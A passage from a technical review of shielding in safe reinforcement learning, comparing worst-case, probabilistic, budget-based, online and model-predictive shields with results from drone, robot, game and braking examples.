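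Averaged over five runs, the shielded agent had no violations. The unshielded agent's violations, which the review plots on a scale up to 1,500, accumulated until it learned to avoid the other drone. Both agents reached a similar reward, but the shielded agent converged in a fraction of the time. The task favors shielding because avoiding the other drone is the hard part, and the shield does it for the agent.

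Recent results suggest that a shield saves the most time when an unshielded agent would spend much of its training on accidents. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive fast along a circle inside a square wall and, in a separate task, to reach a target without hitting any pillars, with five random seeds for each task. A filter that simulated each action and a fallback maneuver in advance prevented every violation in both tasks. It sped up learning substantially on the circle but only slightly on the route to the target. Their explanation is that chasing speed on the circle pushes the car towards the wall, while the direct route to the target is often safe anyway.

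Other studies report faster learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained an agent to plan the path of a drifting car, and found that a filter sped up convergence and raised the average reward. The filter made large corrections at first and smaller ones as training went on. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, shielded agents on a slippery cliff earned high rewards early, while the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but slid into lava throughout training.

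Shielding can also slow learning. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that overriding an agent's actions may slow its exploration, and action aliasing can stall learning altogether. Both problems come from how a post-shield corrects actions, so choosing a better substitute action or adding a penalty can reduce them without allowing unsafe actions.

### Removing the shield

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured how much an agent comes to depend on its filter. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles, with and without a filter, and with and without a penalty for unsafe proposals. They then tested the policies in 1,000 random environments, counting a run as a success if the robot reached the goal without a collision:

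| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The agent trained with only a filter performed almost perfectly while the filter stayed on, but without it, the agent did worse than one that had never had a filter. Adding a penalty removed most of this dependence, but an agent trained with only the penalty did nearly as well in the test without a filter. The filter mainly prevented collisions during training and sped up convergence. It improved the final policy more when Yang and colleagues added noise to the robot's motion. In that test, with no filter running, the agent trained with both a filter and a penalty succeeded in 91.7% of runs, compared with 87.6% for the agent trained with only a penalty.

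The best policy without a filter failed in 7.3% of runs, compared with 1% when the filter was on. Yang and colleagues still ran their humanoid robot without one, because noisy sensors and limited computing power make it difficult to run a filter on the robot itself. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs, so the training carries over to hardware, but it does not replace the filter's guarantee.

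*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead keeps the same filter in training and deployment. Its policies learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. Adding a filter only after training can also cause problems. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a policy unaware of its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the system oscillated between the policy's choices and the filter's corrections.

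### The experience a shield takes away

Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalize and understand its task. For example, a drone that has hit buildings has data on how gusts behave near walls, which might help it fly better at a safe distance. Krasowski and colleagues note that unshielded agents may learn more about the environment's dynamics by trying unsafe actions. Yang and colleagues worry that a filter can restrict exploration so much that a humanoid robot never discovers new or efficient ways to move.

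One reply is Oh and colleagues' theorem that an agent with a perfect filter at all times can learn the best safe policy entirely from safe experience. Such an agent will never be in an unsafe state, so it doesn't need to know what to do there. In their experiments, the filtered agents' final rewards matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered ones.

But the theorem covers only where learning ends up, so a few crashes might still have taught the agent something useful sooner. The reply also holds only if the filter never blocks a safe action and stays in place after training. An agent that will eventually work without the filter needs to learn where the danger is, and it doesn't get that information if the filter silently corrects its mistakes. Penalizing the agent for each correction gives it much of that information without a crash.

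## Allowing a small risk instead of none

If a valve might jam, the worst-case shield has no safe action to allow, even if valves almost never jam. A probabilistic shield avoids this by weighting each outcome by its probability. If the valve jams once in 10,000 openings and the agent opens it ten times an hour, the chance of a jam is about 0.1% per hour, which a designer may accept. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend this approach for sensors and actuators, which rarely fail but can cause catastrophes when they do.

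In return, the designer has to supply the transition probabilities too, and any error in those goes straight into the shield's verdicts.

### The risk of an action

Koenighofer and colleagues define an action as safe if, after taking it, the agent can keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps at or below ε by acting as safely as possible. The horizon h is the number of steps over which the shield predicts, and ε is the risk threshold. The winning region now consists of all states that have at least one safe action.

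Let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable risk from state s within h steps. It is 1 for every unsafe state. For any other state, x(s, 0) = 0 and

x(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The sum for a particular action is the risk of that action, and the shield allows the action if its risk is at most ε. A program computes x for a horizon of one step, then two, and so on. The running time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

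In the drone's grid, there are buildings at 5A and 5B, and the wind blows towards the northeast. The drone goes where it steers with probability p, and otherwise the wind carries it diagonally. From 4A, flying east hits a building either way, while flying north leads to 4B or, in a gust, into 5B. From 3A, flying east leads to 4A or 4B, and flying north leads to 3B or 4B. With the eastward move listed first, the equations are:

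- x(4A, h) = min{1, p · x(4B, h − 1) + (1 − p)}
- x(3A, h) = min{p · x(4A, h − 1) + (1 − p) · x(4B, h − 1), p · x(3B, h − 1) + (1 − p) · x(4B, h − 1)}

Suppose p is 0.95, the drone can only fly north or east, and the building also covers 5C. Over one step, the lowest risk is 0.05 from 4A or 4B and zero from 3B. Over two steps from 3A, flying east therefore has a risk of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05, and flying north has a risk of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. A worst-case shield forbids both moves, because two gusts in a row would carry the drone into the building. A probabilistic shield with ε = 0.03 allows the drone to fly north but not east.

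The verdict also depends on the horizon h. Flying north from 4A has a risk of 0.05 over one step but 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975 over two. Over an infinite horizon, almost any recurring risk becomes a certainty. A failure with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per step has a 63% chance of happening within 10,000 steps. A shield with an infinite horizon would be almost as strict as a worst-case one, so Koenighofer and colleagues suggest setting h to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

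### Flying in the wind

Koenighofer and colleagues tested this with the delivery drone on a larger grid. Each cell has its own wind direction, and at each step the wind has a 5% chance of displacing the drone. They trained one agent without a shield and three with pre-shields. The pre-shields all had a horizon of 20 steps, and their risk thresholds were 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

Agents with lower thresholds committed fewer violations during training. But the agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the one allowed no risk.

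The difference comes from the routes the drone learned. Without a shield, it took the shortest and narrowest path, close to the buildings. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, the shield removed the riskiest routes from the search, and the drone still flew between the buildings but kept slightly more distance. With a threshold of 0, the shield blocked the passage, so the drone had to fly all the way around, which lowered its final reward. The benefit of accepting some risk therefore depends on the map. It was large here because a much shorter route had a risk just low enough for the shield to allow.

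### A threshold relative to the safest action

A fixed threshold can leave the agent with nothing to do. At 4A, with a horizon of two steps, even the safest action has a risk of 9.75%, so a shield with ε = 0.05 would forbid every move. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compare each action with the safest one available. Their δ-shield allows an action a if

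δ · risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action,

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 2%, the limit is 4%, and if it has a risk of 40%, the limit is 80%.

The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has an allowed action. But if the safest action has no risk, any δ above 0 rules out every action with any risk, and the shield is as strict as a worst-case shield. An additive variant avoids this by limiting the difference between an action's risk and the safest action's risk, instead of their ratio.

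Designers can also keep a fixed threshold and add a fallback for when no action meets it. In that case, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows only the safest action, while *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows every action whose safety is within a margin κ of the best.

Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They estimated the ghosts' behavior from observations in small mazes and used a horizon of ten steps. The results cover 300 training games in each maze:

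| Maze | Ghosts | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts the player still lost almost every game. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep the player from being encircled. By the time the danger is within ten steps, every available action may already be risky, and a relative threshold then lets the player choose among them.

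In a second task, the agent drove a forklift through a warehouse with other vehicles. The most dangerous area was near the exit, where every vehicle had to deliver its packages. Without a shield, the agent completed 16% of its runs. Shielding only the two crossings closest to the exit raised this to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Shielding more than eight had very little further effect, so a designer who knows where the danger is may not need to compute a shield for the whole environment.

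### Why small risks add up

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and at each one can choose between a safe action and a faster one that causes a crash with probability 5%. The risk threshold is also 5%. At the first step, the shield calculates that the fast action followed by 19 safe ones has a total risk of 5%, and allows it. If the agent doesn't crash, the shield repeats the calculation at the second step, with the same result. An agent that takes the fast action every time crashes with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

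Each of the 20 calculations is correct but assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible from the next step onwards, which the shield never enforces.

Koenighofer and colleagues discuss a shorter version of this problem, with four steps, a fast action that fails 10% of the time and a limit of 10%. A shield could allow the fast action at every step, allow it only if the agent has not used it before, or never allow it. They prefer the first option, even though it can break the limit, because it follows the same principle as the worst-case shield, which allows any action after which the agent can still meet the specification. They argue that the second option restricts the agent because of earlier risks that did no harm, and that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute. The third can leave the agent with no allowed action in other environments.

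The argument is reasonable if the goal is for a safe way forward to exist at every moment. It doesn't help an operator who has promised a regulator that at most 5% of flights will crash, because that promise covers the whole flight, including the risks the drone took early on and survived. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that under their shield, a sequence of bad choices can violate safety with high probability. They mention that a shield could instead assume the worst possible behavior after each action, but warn that this may be too restrictive and can leave the agent with no allowed action.

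A simple fix is to divide the limit equally among the steps. The total risk of any policy equals the lowest achievable risk at the start plus the expected extra risk that the agent adds at each step. If no step may add more than 0.25%, 20 steps can add at most 5%. But this shield would never allow the fast action, even though taking it once would stay within the limit.

### Why no shield can allow every safe policy

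A better shield would allow risky actions as long as the total risk stayed within the limit, and would interfere only with agents that were going to exceed it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can do both in every environment.

The proof needs only five states. A coin toss sends the agent to a left room or a right room. In each room, the agent can take a safe action, which leads to a good state, or a fatal action, which leads to a bad one. The probability of reaching the bad state must not exceed 50%.

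An agent that would take the fatal action in only one room, left or right, meets the limit, because the coin sends it to that room half the time. An agent that would take it in both rooms always ends up in the bad state.

Suppose the agent is in the left room and proposes the fatal action. Blocking it would interfere with the first agent, whose policy is safe, so a shield that allows every safe policy has to allow the action. By the same reasoning, it has to allow the fatal action in the right room. But then it never stops the third agent, which ends up in the bad state every time.

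The shield cannot distinguish the agents because it observes only one path. In the left room, the first and third agents behave identically, and they differ only in what they would have done in the right room. Giving the shield more memory does not help, since this run contains no information about the other room. Randomizing its response does not help either, because any change to the first agent's choice already interferes with a safe policy.

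The problem does not arise when the limit is zero, because a fatal action in the left room then exceeds the limit whatever the agent would have done in the right one. Each path can therefore be judged separately. For limits strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues add an initial random step to the example. If the limit is 20%, the environment can go straight to the bad state with probability 10%, to the coin toss with probability 20% and to the good state otherwise. The total risk is then 0.1 + 0.2r, where r is the risk after the coin toss, and it stays within 20% exactly when r is at most 50%.

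The theorem applies to shields that receive only the history and the proposed choice. A program with access to the agent's complete policy could calculate the agent's risk in both rooms. But the policy keeps changing during training, and one of the main advantages of a shield is that it works with any agent.

### Assuming the best or the worst about other paths

The shield has no information about the paths not taken, so it must rely on an assumption about them. Heck and colleagues define one shield for each extreme assumption.

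The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total called the incurred risk. At each step, it calculates how far the risk of the agent's choice, assuming safe behavior afterwards, exceeds the lowest achievable risk in that state. It multiplies this difference by the probability of having reached this point and adds the result to the total. Once a choice would push the total above the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start, the shield allows only the safest actions.

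In the 20-step example, the first fast action brings the total to 0.05, which is just within the limit. A second would bring it to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, so the optimistic shield blocks it. This prevents the agent from taking one small risk after another along a single path.

The optimistic shield fails in the two rooms. The fatal action in either room adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the total, which the limit permits. The two risks lie on different paths, so the shield never adds them together. Heck and colleagues prove that the shield allows every safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices on any one path could have come from a safe policy.

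The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It adds up how much safer the agent's choices have been than the worst available ones, and allows a risky action only once this total is large enough to guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. In the two rooms, it always blocks the fatal action, because the agent might have taken it in the other room too. In the 20-step example, it blocks the fast action until the last step, because only then can no further fast actions follow.

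This shield always keeps the risk within the limit. It interferes only if the agent's choices so far are compatible with some unsafe policy, but most agents' choices are, most of the time. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, the shield was about as strict as a worst-case shield.

### Granting permissions one at a time

Between these extremes, the risks a shield allows can be fixed in advance. In the two rooms, it could allow the fatal action on the left and forbid it on the right, or the reverse. It could also allow the fatal action with a probability of up to 30% on the left and 70% on the right. All these shields are safe, and none can allow more without exceeding the limit. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated and prove that at least one exists for every MDP and every limit.

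The construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a list of choices the agent has made or proposed, each with the history that led to it. For each choice, a program calculates the highest risk that any agent could reach if the shield also allowed that choice. If this risk is within the limit, the shield permanently allows the choice. Otherwise, the program skips it. The shield is safe at every stage, and it approaches a saturated shield as the list grows.

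The order of the list affects which actions the shield allows. If the fatal action on the left comes first, it uses up the whole limit, and the shield will never allow the one on the right, even if that one would have earned far more reward.

An offline shield takes its list from a log of earlier behavior. An online shield starts without a log and updates its permissions after each episode, so it blocks a risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. This delay is necessary because, if the shield updated its permissions at every step, an agent sent to the left room by the coin could propose the fatal action and get permission immediately, since nothing had used up the limit yet. The same would happen in the right room, so the agent would always reach the bad state.

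Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a slippery corridor, two drone-delivery tasks and a power-management task, in which a device has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. In each task, they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one and a random one. The table shows the greedy agent's risk in the power-management task, which was 0.479 without a shield. The brackets show the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

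| Shield | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0.000 (77%) | 0.000 (77%) | 0.000 (77%) |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.479 (100%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.479 (100%) |
| Optimistic | 0.165 (100%) | 0.161 (100%) | 0.165 (100%) |
| Online | 0.010 (79%) | 0.047 (84%) | 0.062 (87%) |
| Offline | 0.010 (79%) | 0.050 (85%) | 0.097 (91%) |

The additive δ-shield had no effect at any of the three limits. Each of the agent's actions added so little risk that the shield allowed it, yet together they led to failure almost half the time. The online and offline shields kept the risk within every limit while allowing more actions than the worst-case shield did.

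The figures for the optimistic and online shields come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, while the others are calculated exactly. The optimistic shield allowed practically everything the greedy agent did, yet its risk is estimated at about 0.165, compared with 0.479 for the agent without a shield, so the simulations probably miss failures after step 50. The offline shield is therefore fairer to compare with the unshielded agent. Heck and colleagues prove that the online shield is safe, so its compliance with the limits doesn't depend on these simulations.

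In the other tasks, the benefit varied widely. For the greedy agent in the corridor, the worst-case shield allowed 2% of actions, while the online shield allowed 20% with a limit of 0.1 and 94% with a limit of 0.2. For the random agent in the smaller drone task, the online shield allowed no more actions than the worst-case shield, probably because permissions apply to exact histories and a random agent rarely repeats one.

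The additive δ-shield did better in a few cases. For the greedy agent in the larger drone task, with a limit of 0.2, it allowed 92% of actions at a risk of 0.139, while the online shield allowed 73%. But in the smaller drone task with the same limit, the additive δ-shield left the greedy agent's risk at 0.240, above the limit, so a designer who uses it has to check afterwards whether the limit held.

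Heck and colleagues also built memoryless shields, whose permissions depend only on the current state. These need less data because one permission covers every history that leads to that state. In the power-management task, a memoryless shield kept the greedy agent's risk at 0.155 under a limit of 0.2 and allowed 92% of its actions, slightly more than the offline shield. But in the corridor with a limit of 0.1, the memoryless shield was no better than the worst-case shield, while the offline shield allowed ten times as many of the greedy agent's actions.

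The online shield added moderate computational overhead. It handled at least 700 actions per second, compared with between 2,200 and 2,900 for the worst-case shield, and needed up to 432 megabytes of additional memory. The largest model had about 87,000 states.

### Carrying a risk budget

Another way around the impossibility theorem is to make the agent commit itself before chance decides which path it takes. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number q to the state, which represents the risk that the agent may still take. At the start, q equals the overall limit. At each step, the agent chooses an action a and also assigns a budget α(s′) to every state s′ that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

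- The average of the new budgets, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current one: Σ P(s, a, s′) · α(s′) ≤ q.
- No budget may be lower than the risk that is unavoidable in that state: α(s′) ≥ β(s′), where β is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk.

An unsafe state always has a budget of 1. In the 20-step example with a limit of 5%, the fast action requires 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × α ≤ 0.05, which holds only if α = 0. The agent can therefore take the fast action once, at any step, and has no budget left afterwards.

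In the two rooms, the agent has to divide its budget before the coin lands. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each, which allows it to take the fatal action with probability one half in either room. Assigning 1 to both would require a starting budget of 1, but the agent has only 0.5. The theorem does not apply because the shield now receives information about what the agent may do on the other path. The agent has to learn how to assign budgets, though, so this shield can't simply be attached to an existing agent.

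The safety proof uses the fact that the average budget starts at 5% and never increases. Every run that reaches an unsafe state has a budget of 1 when it gets there. If more than 5% of runs reached an unsafe state, the average budget would be above 5%, so at most 5% of runs can reach one.

Any error in the bound β must be an overestimate. The recursion from the drone's grid, repeated for increasingly long horizons, approaches the true long-run risk from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also approaches the risk from above and stops when the two estimates are close enough. They prove that with the exact value of β, the best policy under the shield is also the best among all policies that respect the limit. Unlike a worst-case shield, this one therefore reduces the achievable reward no further than the limit itself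 does.

The experiments used PPO in six environments, with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest environment was a Pac-Man maze with one ghost, whose safety model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and testing in every environment. In the four grid worlds with a maximum reward of 1, it reached or almost reached that maximum. Two standard methods for learning under a cost constraint, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, also appeared to learn the constraint, but neither achieved a good reward in all environments.

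The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO. The difference was large in two grid worlds where the agent had to get past a field of lava and moved in a random direction 4% of the time. Ordinary PPO immediately learned to walk straight ahead, which is the best route if safety doesn't matter, while the shielded agent had to find a safer way across or around. The shielded agent still needed at most 100,000 steps in any environment.

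All these results assume that the transition probabilities relevant to safety are known. *ProSh* extends the budget idea to environments without a known model, but its budget limits an expected discounted cost and its conditions hold only approximately.

The limit also applies to each episode separately, both for the budget and for Heck and colleagues' shields. An agent that trains for 20,000 episodes with a limit of 1% may cause up to 200 accidents on average. To keep the expected number below one, the designer would have to set the limit below 1 in 20,000. A shield with a limit that low can gain little over a worst-case shield. In the power-management task, even a limit of 1% raised the share of the greedy agent's actions that the shield allowed from 77% to only 79%.

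## Checking an action at the moment of choice

Most of the shields described so far require an analysis of the entire safety model, but many tasks have too many states for this. An Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of working memory, which can hold 2^1024 (about 10^308) different contents. No program can evaluate them all, but a five-minute game at 60 frames a second passes through at most 18,000. A shield can therefore avoid most of this computation by evaluating only the states the agent reaches.

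Robots have the same problem. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, points out that a robot's state must include the positions of obstacles if it is to handle new surroundings, and that the computation needed to check every state can grow exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, a robot with four variables has 10^8 states. Adding two coordinates for each of five obstacles raises this to 10^28.

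A coarser abstraction would shrink the model, but it can make the shield so strict that the agent never finds its best policy (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020, *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*). Checking actions one at a time avoids this problem, but the calculation has to finish before the agent acts.

### Using the time between decisions

Many agents don't have to make a decision at every time step. A service robot driving down a corridor, for example, chooses a direction only when it reaches the end. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues use the driving time to evaluate the safety of the choices at the next junction. They call this online shielding. Offline shielding evaluates all choices before the robot starts operating.

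Other robots keep moving during the drive, so the program builds a small MDP that starts from the present moment. This MDP contains every position the others could occupy when the robot arrives, the probability of each, and everything that could happen in the h steps after that. The program then calculates each corridor's collision risk as the probabilistic shields described earlier do. The shield blocks the corridors that fail a relative threshold like the one in Jansen and colleagues' δ-shield.

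If another robot picks a direction in the meantime, the program can repeat the calculation with less uncertainty and reuse most of the earlier results. It doesn't need to recalculate a corridor with zero risk, because that corridor was safe whatever the other robots did.

The test case was a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake through a maze and tries to eat all its apples first. A snake loses if it runs into the other snake's body or its own. The state has to include the position and shape of both snakes, and the number of possible shapes grows exponentially with the snakes' length.

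*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an extended version of the 2020 paper, reports how long the shield took to compute for horizons between 10 and 29 steps. Up to a horizon of 17, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below a second but the worst case was about three seconds. Close to 30 steps, the average exceeded ten seconds and the worst cases took minutes. The time grew exponentially with the horizon but hardly at all with the length of the snakes. Jansen and colleagues' offline shield for a similar game on a map of comparable size took about six hours to compute, with a horizon of ten steps and only one opponent at a time.

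The comparison somewhat favors online shielding, because the six-hour calculation is done only once, while an online shield has to calculate again at every junction. In a simulator there is no driving time during which the shield can calculate, so an agent that trains for a million decisions at half a second each would spend almost six days waiting for its shield, unless the program stores and reuses the results.

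With the shield's horizon set to 15, a simple Q-learning agent never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield still on, while an agent trained and tested without a shield won 54.

The extended paper also tested what happens when the shield is removed. Four agents with neural networks played 1,000 games each on another map. Without a shield, the agent trained without one won 870 games, and the three trained with shields won between 698 and 776. With the shield on, all four won between 906 and 925. Two of the three agents trained with shields had received a penalty for every blocked action, but this helped much less than in Yang and colleagues' robot experiments, where it removed most of the dependence on the shield. The paper suggests that the penalty may come too long before the crash for the agent to connect the two.

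Online shielding has no guaranteed maximum computing time. The robot may reach the junction before the shield finishes computing, so it must be able to wait there safely, which a factory robot can do but an airplane can't. If every state requires a decision, the shield has no spare time, and the small MDP becomes large. The method still needs a model of the other agents, in this case the probabilities with which they choose each corridor.

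### Searching ahead in an emulator

The exact rules of an Atari game exist only as machine code inside an emulator, a program that imitates the console, so nobody has a complete model of the game that a shield-building tool could read. But a program can copy the emulator's current state, try some actions in the copy and observe what happens.

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) first used this access to measure how safe trained agents are. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, such as never losing a life or, in the shooting game Assault, never letting the gun overheat. They ran seven trained agents from 30 different starting states in each game. Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, only 72 had no violation in any run. There were 24 properties that every agent violated, including the overheating rule, which an agent can always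 obey by not firing for a moment.

Before each action, the bounded-prescience shield simulates the agent's plan for the next H steps. If no safety violation occurs, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the shield rewinds the emulator, tries other action sequences, and picks the action the agent ranks highest among those that begin a safe sequence. If there is no safe sequence, the agent's original choice goes ahead.

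An Atari controller has 18 possible actions, so in the worst case the search covers 18^H sequences of H steps. That is 5,832 sequences for three steps, about 1.9 million for five and about 3.6 trillion for ten. The search is usually much shorter because the agent's own plan is safe most of the time.

Finding one safe sequence is enough only because these games are deterministic once they have started. A sequence that is safe for the drone in still air may not be safe in wind, so the shield would have to consider every possible gust after every action.

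Giacobbe and Kroening tested a shield with a five-step horizon on agents trained with two standard algorithms, DQN and IQN. With the shield and no retraining, both agents satisfied all the properties the researchers had classified as shallow, meaning that an agent can always avoid a violation by acting differently within the last ten frames before it. But the DQN agent had no safe run for 26 properties, with or without the shield, and the same was true of the IQN agent for 21. A later Atari shield, in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), looks ahead in a learned model instead of the emulator.

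### What a short horizon misses

One property in the Atari study is that the ball in Bowling should hit at least one pin. The throw that causes a miss happens hundreds of frames before the miss, so a shield that looks five steps ahead detects the problem only when the ball is about to pass the pins. To prevent a bad throw, the shield would have to search hundreds of frames ahead, which is impossible when the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of frames.

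The same thing can happen to a car. Suppose it drives towards a wall at 20 meters per second, can brake at 5 meters per second squared, and has a shield that looks one second ahead. Under full braking, the car covers 17.5 meters in the next second. As long as the wall is farther away than that, braking can prevent a collision within the second, so the shield lets the car keep its speed. At 17.5 meters, even full braking can't prevent a collision, and the car hits the wall at 15 meters per second. To stop in time, it should have started braking at least 40 meters from the wall.

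This shield has the right safety predicate and dynamics, but its horizon is shorter than the four seconds the car needs to stop. The backward algorithm for safety games avoids this problem because it keeps adding dangerous states until it finds no more. A forward search stops after a fixed number of steps, so the designer has to know how far in advance an accident becomes inevitable.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* recommends a horizon longer than the distance between neighboring junctions. That covers the moves until the snake reaches the next junction, but the opponent can still trap it several junctions later, much as the ghosts encircled the player in Pac-Man.

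### Making sure the backup policy still works

A short simulation can support a permanent guarantee if it ends in a state where the agent can remain safe forever. A car standing still in front of a wall, for example, won't hit it later. Bastani's method, model predictive shielding, is based on this idea. The designer supplies a backup policy and a set of states in which that policy keeps the robot safe indefinitely. A state is recoverable if the backup policy takes the robot from there into this set within N steps, without passing through an unsafe state. At each time step, the shield does the following:

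1. It simulates the proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation shows that the resulting state is recoverable, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

The safety proof uses induction. The robot starts in a recoverable state. If the proposed action passes the test, the next state is recoverable by definition. If the action fails, the backup policy takes one step, and since the current state was recoverable, the next one is too. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the two facts the proof relies on: every recoverable state is safe, and the backup policy never leads out of the set of recoverable states.

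A short horizon is therefore much less dangerous here than in the Atari shield. The bounded-prescience shield allows a fatal action if five steps are too few to reveal the danger. If N is too small for the backup-policy test, the simulated car doesn't stop within N steps, so the test fails and the real car brakes earlier than necessary.

The test also takes little computation, because it follows a single path of at most N + 1 steps instead of searching 18^H sequences. If the computer runs out of time, the shield can treat the test as failed and use the backup policy, which is always available. An online shield has no such fallback unless the robot can wait.

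The tradeoff is that the shield may block safe actions, because some states in the winning region are not recoverable, although every recoverable state is in the winning region. For example, if a car's backup policy can only brake, the shield will never let the car get so close to an obstacle that it could avoid it only by steering. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* adds that model predictive shielding replaces an unsafe action with one specific safe action, while an online shield lets the agent choose among all the safe ones.

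A better backup policy makes the shield more permissive, and Bastani suggests training one with reinforcement learning if there is no obvious choice. Only the part of the policy that keeps the robot safe at rest needs a safety proof, because the shield tests the part that brings the robot to rest in simulation every time. That proof is trivial for a car, but a pole balanced on a moving cart falls over at the slightest disturbance. Bastani adds a feedback controller and computes a region around the upright position in which the controller keeps the pole from falling. The computation uses a polynomial approximation of the equations of motion, so the proof strictly applies only to the approximation.

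In the experiment, a learned policy had to move the cart to the right without letting the pole tilt by more than 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees). In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the policy was safe even without a shield, and the shield only reduced the distance the cart covered. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy spent almost all its time in unsafe states, while the shielded one was always safe. A version of the shield whose backup policy could only hold the pole steady was equally safe, but the cart hardly moved.

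Bastani assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic and that the robot perceives obstacles accurately. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends the method to random disturbances with a known distribution. The backup controller keeps the robot within a "tube" around a planned path. Li and Bastani estimate the tube's width from simulated runs, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

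To account for obstacles beyond the range of the robot's sensors, *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) treats everything the robot can't yet observe as unsafe. The robot keeps its current shield until it has a new one that covers its present state.

Corsi and colleagues compute one shield per obstacle in advance and combine the relevant ones as needed. This avoids computing each new shield from scratch, which would be slow, or preparing one for every combination of n possible obstacles, which would require 2^n shields. An action must be allowed by all the relevant shields, but it can still lead to a state where they conflict. For example, the shield for an obstacle on the left may require the robot to turn right while the shield for an obstacle on the right requires it to turn left. The program therefore removes actions that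 lead to such states, and repeats this until no such actions remain. In their navigation experiments, the preparation took a few minutes and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Recomputing the shield each time was up to five times slower.

### The braking calculation

For a vehicle on a straight line, the backup-policy test reduces to a formula. Suppose a car moves at speed v and its shield makes a decision every T seconds. The agent wants to accelerate at rate A, and the backup policy is to brake at rate B. If the car accelerates for T seconds and then brakes to a stop, it covers

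vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

The first two terms are the distance covered while accelerating. The last is the braking distance from the new speed, v + AT. The shield allows the car to accelerate only if the gap to the obstacle is at least the sum of these terms.

Suppose a car moving at v = 10 m/s accelerates at A = 2 m/s² for T = 0.5 s and then brakes at B = 5 m/s². It covers 5 + 0.25 = 5.25 meters while accelerating and reaches 11 m/s. It then needs 121/10 = 12.1 meters to stop, so accelerating is safe only if the gap is at least 17.35 meters.

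If the gap is only 15 meters, the shield makes the car brake, but not necessarily to a standstill. After half a second, the car is moving at 7.5 m/s with 10.6 meters left. Accelerating would require 11.2 meters, so the shield keeps braking. After another half second, the car is moving at 5 m/s with 7.5 meters left. Accelerating would now require 6.35 meters, so the shield returns control to the agent.

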